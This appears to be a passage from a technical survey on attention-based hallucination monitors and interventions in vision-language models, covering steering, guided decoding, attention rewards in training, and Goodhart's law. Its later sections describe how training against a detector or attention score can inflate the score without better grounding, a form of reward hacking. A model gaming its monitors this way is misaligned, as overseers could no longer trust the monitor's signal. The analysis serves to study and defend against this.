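| System attention deleted, not moved | 45.7% | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| PAI, for comparison | 45.6% | 90.2% | 78.7% |

Moving attention to the question helped more on HallusionBench than moving it to the image, and PAI had almost no effect. The same order held on four other benchmarks. Deleting attention to the system part without moving it elsewhere did little, as one would expect if that attention fell mostly on sinks with short value vectors. Chan and colleagues conclude that the image and the question both get too little attention in these layers because too much goes to the system part.

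However, always answering "no" on HallusionBench would give an accuracy of 57.8%, almost the same as the best result in the table. The accuracies and shares of "yes" answers imply that, without steering, the model said "yes" to about 92% of the questions where that was right and 88% of those where it was wrong. After the transfer from system to question, these shares fell to 47% and 34%. The gap grew from 4 to 13 points, so the model distinguished the two kinds of question better, but most of the change was a general shift towards "no".

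That shift could also explain the losses on MME, where the unsteered model already said "yes" too rarely (42% of the time). Chan and colleagues suggest instead that attention to the system part makes the model rely on a coarse summary of its input, which is good enough to recognise a film poster but not to notice small differences. In support, they found that steering made the vectors of the image and the question less similar. One could test the two explanations by requiring a higher probability before the model says "yes", without changing attention, and seeing whether accuracy changes in the same way.

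These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because a one-word answer and a long description can fail for different reasons. But they show that too little attention to the image doesn't explain all hallucinations.

### Changing the content instead of the weights

An attention weight only scales a value vector, so an experiment can also leave the weights alone and change the value vectors. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) did this in a vision-language model's vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors for the language model. In the encoder's middle layers, attention concentrates on a few parts of the picture. Kim and colleagues took the 25% of image tokens that got the least attention there and replaced their value vectors with the average for the whole image.

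Replacing the value vectors of tokens with low attention reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 30.8%, while F1 for the objects mentioned stayed at 74. Replacing a random 25% of the value vectors reduced the share to 39.6%, so about a third of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing tokens with low attention. When the model processed its original descriptions again with the changed values, the probability of hallucinated object words fell by about 14%, and the probability of real ones fell by 2%.

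A token with a low weight can therefore contribute to an error, and someone looking only for high weights would miss it. The experiment also raised the average share of attention that the language model gave the image while writing its descriptions, from 0.09 to 0.15, without directly manipulating that attention. Low attention to the image may therefore be partly a result of poor image vectors, which can also cause the hallucinations directly.

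### What steering can tell about a monitor

An intervention can reduce errors without showing that the monitor that inspired it works. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 40 with low attention to the source and 60 with normal attention, and steering corrects 30 of them, all from the group with normal attention. The error rate falls by 30%, but low attention caused none of the corrected errors. The result also doesn't measure false alarms, which depend on how often attention to the source is low but the answer is correct.

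Attention can still predict errors even when changing it doesn't reduce them. If a model's lack of knowledge causes both low attention and the error, low attention predicts the error, but raising it doesn't correct the error. Steering can also fail because the developer chose the wrong heads, layers or strength, or because it also raised attention to irrelevant parts of the source. It can do little for a model that already attends to the right evidence but misreads it.

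To test whether low attention causes the errors that a monitor flags, a developer can steer attention in the same way on flagged and unflagged errors and compare the share of each that becomes right. If low attention is the cause, steering should correct a larger share of the flagged errors. It should raise attention only to the level usual in right answers, because a much larger increase may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this objection to hand-set weights in 2019. As controls, the developer should also change attention to irrelevant tokens by the same amount, and steer answers that were already right to count how many become wrong.

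### Intervening only when the risk looks high

Steering every word can spoil good answers, so some methods act only when an error seems likely. Lei and colleagues' context-aware intervention acts only in the last few layers, and only if the entropy of the model's word predictions at that layer is above a threshold. It then compares the current token's vector in the lowest layer with each part of the picture and raises attention most for the most similar parts.

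Changing attention alone lowered the share of faulty descriptions from 56.6% to 43.6%, compared with 54.8% for PAI's uniform boost. Adding contrastive decoding lowered it to 39.6%. The attention changes added 3% to the time per token, and the full method added 47%. Lei and colleagues tuned their own method but left the other methods at their default settings, so the true difference from PAI may be smaller.

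The method can miss errors that the model makes confidently. In an example from its developers, the model's description mentioned a plane that was not in the picture, but the model was confident, so the entropy stayed below the threshold and the method did not intervene.

*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention statistics to decide when to intervene, but does not change the attention weights. It trains a small network on the model's attention to the image in every head and on four averages: attention to the prompt, attention to the words already written, the ratio of the latter to image attention, and the entropy of the attention. The network uses the most recent tokens to estimate the risk that a hallucinated object is about to follow. If the risk is high, HALMES switches on contrastive decoding.

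Contrastive decoding can increase errors when it is always on. With Qwen3-VL-8B, four of the five versions that Hu and colleagues tested raised the share of faulty descriptions from 33.6% under ordinary sampling to between 35% and 39%. With HALMES controlling when they were applied, the share was between 29% and 32% for all five. But on AMBER, a second set of images, HALMES made two of the five versions worse with the same model, and it sometimes blocked a correction that would have helped.

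HALMES switches contrastive decoding on for about 70% of the words, which is not very selective. To test whether the timing matters, Hu and colleagues also switched it on at random for the same share of words. The table gives averages over the five versions on 100 images.

| When contrastive decoding is on | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.0% | 38.8% |
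| Always | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| At random, 70% of words | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| When HALMES detects a risk | 32.4% | 44.8% |

The timing clearly helps, and in this test HALMES didn't achieve its result by leaving out real objects. But the timing could depend largely on word position. Hu and colleagues discarded from the training data every real object that came after the first hallucinated one in a description. The remaining real objects therefore tend to come early, and a network can learn to treat late words as risky. This may also have inflated the network's AUROC of 0.91. A simple control would be to switch on contrastive decoding after the first 30% of each description, without reading any attention weights.

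Their data also complicate the advice to raise image attention in the middle layers. Before a model named a hallucinated object, its attention to the image was lower than normal in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep layers. A model can therefore attend more to the image in those later layers and still name something that isn't there.

### Where a model attends and whether an intervention helps

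In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) treated changing the answer and improving it as separate requirements for an intervention. They edited the image's contribution to the model's vectors and answer scores, not the model's attention weights.

To see where an edit has an effect, researchers applied the same edit at equal strength in one layer after another. Its effect on the answer was 14 to 26 times as large in the earlier layers as in the later ones, depending on the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect became weak at layer 12 of 32, but when asked about a bowl, the model still attended to the area around the bowl in layer 24. Attention to an object in a given layer therefore doesn't mean changing the object's representation there will change the answer.

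To see when a change helps, researchers blanked out the image vectors, measured which answer the model then preferred, and subtracted that preference from its normal scores. Suppose a bus is yellow. If the model prefers "red" without the image, subtraction can correct a wrong answer, but if it prefers "yellow", subtraction can spoil a right one. Subtraction lowered accuracy by 0.4, 4.9 and 0.3 points on three models when it was applied to every question about attributes such as colour.

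Zhou and colleagues could not use attention maps to decide when to subtract, because no rule held across the models and types of error they tested. On 300 questions for each of four models, they compared attention to the object in question when the model correctly said the object was there and when it missed the object. They also looked at attention to related objects when the model wrongly said "yes". They therefore left attention out of their method and used labelled images to choose when to subtract, based on how strongly the model preferred one answer without the image and how stable that preference was. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points on the same three models.

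Attention helped HALMES decide when to intervene, but HALMES had labels for each model and used every head separately. Zhou and colleagues instead looked for a common rule in where the attention fell. A developer who wants to steer only risky answers therefore needs labelled examples from the model in use, including correct answers that the intervention might spoil.

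## Choosing outputs or training a model by the score

HALMES uses attention statistics to decide when to intervene. A developer can also optimize for a score directly, by generating several texts and keeping the one that scores best, or by training the model to score well.

### Guided decoding with Lookback Lens

Choosing among candidates does not change the model or its attention weights. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, scored them with Lookback Lens, added the best one to the answer, and repeated the process, so an 80-token summary takes ten selections. The candidates have to be several tokens long because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so every possible next token has the same attention weights.

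Chuang and colleagues trained the detector only on summaries of one set of news articles, then used it on another set (XSum), on questions about documents, and on conversations. The table compares it with other detectors and with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

| What chose the text | Correct XSum summaries | Correct answers to questions | Faithfulness in conversation (1–10) |
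|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0% | 71.2% | 6.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% | 6.27 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% | 5.71 |
| Entailment, same training data | 44.1% | 72.5% | 5.72 |
| Large entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% | 6.12 |

Using Lookback Lens to choose among sampled candidates cut the number of hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. Using the hidden-state detector on candidates sampled in the same way didn't help, so the gain on summaries must come from how the candidates were chosen rather than from sampling. On questions, every detector improved on greedy decoding by at least 1.3 points, so part of the gain from Lookback Lens there may have another source.

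But the hidden-state detector had the higher AUROC on windows of text from its own training task, so AUROC on familiar data poorly predicts how well a detector chooses among new candidates.

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the XSum summaries. If it misses some kind of unsupported statement, the detector will learn to accept such statements and the evaluation will miss them too. This effect is probably small, because GPT-4o's labels closely matched human judgement. The question-answering results don't have this problem, because each answer was graded against a reference text.

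The method can't help when all eight candidates are wrong, and sampling them takes extra computing time. When Chuang and colleagues moved the detector to Llama-2-13B-Chat, the gain on XSum shrank to 3.2 points. Changing both the model and the task produced no clear gain.

### HaloProbe compared with steering

Zohrabi and colleagues used HaloProbe, their detector of hallucinated objects, in two ways. In the first, the vision-language model writes five candidates of 20 tokens, and the software keeps the one with the lowest value of

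$$S = n_{\text{hal}} + s_{\text{hal}} - 0.1\,(n_{\text{corr}} + s_{\text{corr}})$$

Here $n_{\text{hal}}$ is the number of objects that HaloProbe flags as hallucinated, and $n_{\text{corr}}$ is the number it accepts. The *s* terms add up its confidence in those decisions and mainly break ties. One flagged object counts about as much as ten accepted ones.

In the second, the model first writes a complete description. The software marks the flagged objects, and GPT-5 deletes them and repairs the grammar. GPT-5 receives only the text, not the picture.

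The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contain a hallucinated object. Ordinary beam search keeps several continuations and picks the most probable text at the end.

| Method | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| OPERA | – | 44.6% |
| PAI | 34.5% | 33.5% |
| AD-HH | 29.6% | – |
| Middle-layer steering | 25.0% | – |
| HaloProbe, editing by GPT-5 | 17.6% | – |
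| HaloProbe, choosing among candidates | – | 25.2% |

Zohrabi and colleagues ran PAI themselves but took the figures for OPERA, AD-HH and middle-layer steering from those methods' own papers, which used different random samples of photographs. Such figures can differ by several points. Sun and colleagues, for example, measured 35.2% for AD-HH.

Unlike the steering methods, the editing version also uses a much stronger outside model. When HaloProbe only chose among LLaVA's own candidates, it did about as well as middle-layer steering (25.2% against 25.0%). It did better than middle-layer steering on two other models, Shikra (19.6% against 23.8%) and MiniGPT-4 (10.3% against 21.4%). Editing also worked on newer models, lowering the share from 24.8% to 12.2% on Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% on InternVL3.5. F1 for the objects mentioned hardly changed, so the improvement doesn't come from deleting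 large numbers of real objects.

Attention adds little to these results, as the earlier tests with parts of HaloProbe removed suggest. Without attention, the share rises by 1.2 points when choosing among candidates and by 2.4 points when editing.

The same word-matching tool labelled HaloProbe's training data and graded the results. When the tool wrongly counts a word as a hallucination, HaloProbe can learn the mistake, and deleting the word then looks like an improvement, even in tests on new photographs.

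Choosing among candidates has one clear advantage over steering because the model generates the text normally. Zohrabi and colleagues measured how an attention intervention changed 500 LLaVA descriptions. The longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average, and the share of redundant word pairs rose from 9% to 15%. In one extreme case, a description of a rice dish kept repeating "rice pilaf".

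### Why picking the best of many favours the score's mistakes

A score that is usually right can still choose badly, because a search through many candidates is also a search for the rare ones that the score gets wrong. Suppose a model produces three kinds of answer to a question, and a higher score is meant to indicate a better answer:

- 50% are right and score 0.7.
- 45% are wrong and score 0.3.
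- 5% are wrong but score 0.9.

A randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. The next table shows the results of having software keep the highest-scoring of several independent answers.

| Candidates | Chosen answers that are right | Average score | AUROC among chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
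| 8 | 66% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 19% | 0.86 | 0.00 |

With four candidates, the chance that at least one is of the misleading kind is only 19%, and choosing by score helps a lot. With 32, the chance is 81%, and most of the chosen answers are wrong. The average score keeps rising as candidates are added, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

The last column shows a problem that remains even when selection works. With four candidates, the model is right far more often than before, but most of the remaining errors now score higher than the right answers, so the developer can't use the same score again to flag errors among the chosen answers. Real scores overlap more than these do, so the effect is usually less extreme. A developer should still count errors with several different numbers of candidates, and use a different signal to monitor the chosen answers.

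### Attention terms in training

Training changes the parameters that compute the attention weights. Developers can add an attention term to the loss, the number that training minimises. *ReLoop* (2025) uses such a term to pull a model's attention maps towards a reference map that software constructs. *MHSA* (2026) trains a small network to correct the attention maps until a hallucination detector no longer flags them. Two further loss terms keep the corrections small and the output close to the reference answer. Because the network is trained to pass the detector, a pass is no longer independent evidence that an output is sound.

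Most of the recent methods use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct and has the required format. The methods below add attention to this in different ways:

- Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, reward attention to the object a question is about, compared with the average for the whole image. They measure it at the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain.
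- Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, reward the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the system prompt. They also use this idea in the loss during an earlier stage of training.
- Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, reward strong and focused attention to images of documents and tables.
- Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, reward attention to the parts of a picture that aren't white.
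- Zheng, Yu and Sun (2026), in *VAttnPO*, use attention only to divide the credit for an answer among its tokens. The average credit still depends on whether the answer is correct.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. Each study used its own set of tests, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Study and model | Comparison run | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.9 | 64.3 |
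| Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.9 | 77.7 |
| Lilienthal and colleagues, Molmo 2 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| Lilienthal and colleagues, Gemma 4 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The strongest case for an attention reward comes from Ou and colleagues. Their attention and format rewards, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy from 59.6% to 64.0%, while an accuracy reward raised it to only 60.9%. The choice of tokens matters, since rewarding attention at every token gave only 60.5%. However, their main comparison lists 65.7% for the model that scores 64.0% here, so differences of a point or two may mean little. On a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, the attention reward beat the accuracy reward by only 0.5 points.

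Luo and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their comparison run had no reinforcement learning, so some or all of the last 3.5 points of accuracy could come from rewarding correct answers. Over the whole procedure, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 56.1% while their attention ratio rose from 7.5 to 18.9. They also found a correlation of 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy across ten models. But this doesn't show that the ratio can separate one model's right answers from its wrong ones, which a monitor has to do.

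Cho and colleagues got most of their gain by having training ignore some of the tokens in correct answers. They found that in 35% of correct answers to questions that required reasoning about text-heavy images, the model had misread something along the way. The misread tokens tended to have weaker and more scattered attention to the image, so training ignores tokens in correct answers that combine low attention to the image with high attention entropy. This raised accuracy from 64.7% to 74.9%, while ignoring random tokens lowered it to 62.4%, so attention does help to find the tokens to skip. The attention reward then added the 2.8 points in the table.

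*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested a simpler reward, the overall share of attention on the image. This reward brought little or no gain and noticeably worsened performance on some tasks. The paper's explanation is that attention doesn't show whether a model uses visual features effectively, and that a higher share isn't always better.

None of the five studies in the table reports an AUROC for its attention score on the trained model's own answers, so we don't know whether the score still predicted errors after training. They measure accuracy, and some measure how far attention moved, but better accuracy after training on an attention score is not evidence that the score still works as a monitor. Ou and colleagues found that attention to the relevant object rose at almost all tokens, so an alarm set before training would need a new threshold, as it does after steering.

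### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually happens in training: the model exaggerates features, such as answer length, that go with a high score but don't cause success.

Attention scores are especially exposed to this, because they can change while the output stays the same. Consider a head that divides its attention between one source token and an attention sink whose value vector is zero:

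| | Weight on source | Length of source's value vector | Length of the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| After training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The grounding score has quadrupled, but the head passes on the same vector and the model gives the same answer. A reward based on the weight would rise just as it would if the model had started using its source better. Pruthi and colleagues also showed in 2020 that training can lower a model's attention to chosen words while the model still uses them.

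Training can also raise a ratio by lowering its denominator. Luo and colleagues' ratio of attention on the image to attention on the system prompt is 0.29 if the image has 0.2 of the attention and the system prompt has 0.7. Moving half of the system prompt's share to the user's question doubles the ratio to 0.57, although attention to the image hasn't changed. A confounder can also raise the score. Attention to the image usually falls as a description gets longer, so a model trained to raise its average attention to the image could do so by writing less.

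In the most useful control, Lilienthal and colleagues replaced the mask of non-white areas with random masks, so that the reward no longer depended on what the picture showed. Accuracy was 11.4% to 12.1% with the random masks and 11.5% with the real one. Any benefit Molmo 2 got from the reward therefore didn't depend on attending to meaningful parts of the picture. The real reward also made attention more concentrated, which could easily be mistaken for better grounding on a heat map. Lilienthal and colleagues warn against treating these maps as a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning.

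Luo and Cho and their colleagues give the attention reward only for correct answers, so a model can't increase its reward for a wrong answer by attending to the image. But higher attention alone can still increase the reward for a correct answer, even if the model misread part of the image. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) adds a stricter condition. It hides the evidence in the image, finds the tokens whose predictions change as a result, and rewards attention to the image at those tokens, again only when the answer is correct. This ties the reward to tokens whose predictions depend on the image, though the attention weights there can still rise without the model reading the image any better.

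### Keeping a separate measure of failure

The safest protection is a measure of failure that plays no part in selection or training. Before starting, the developer sets aside labelled questions and decides how to grade the answers. The grading shouldn't rely on attention or on the tool or model that labelled the detector's training data. People can grade a sample, or software can compare the answers with known facts.

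In Cho and colleagues' fidelity measure, for example, a language model compares each reasoning step with the original text behind the image, without access to the attention weights. Their method raised fidelity from 77.6% to 83.5%, which is better evidence of improved reading than a rise in attention would be. The measure also revealed a problem in another trained model, Vision-R1, whose accuracy rose by 2.8 points while its fidelity fell by 1.3 points.

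The developer then needs a comparison run that differs only in the attention score. For selection, this means choosing at random among the same candidates. For training, it means using the same data and the same other rewards without the attention term, and ideally a further run with a meaningless one, such as a random mask. Afterwards, the developer grades new answers from each version and computes the score's AUROC on them. The same rise in the score can accompany very different results:

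| | Errors in 1,000 answers | Average score | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison run | 200 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Result A | 150 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Result B | 150 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Result C | 200 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

In A, the model has improved and the monitor still works, although its alarm needs a new threshold. In B, the model has improved but needs a different monitor. In C, the model has not improved and the monitor no longer works.

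The separate measure can become unreliable too. If a developer tries 20 training runs and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the same 1,000 questions, that run will look better than it is, because it was chosen for its score on those questions. The final error count therefore needs questions that nobody has used to choose between versions.
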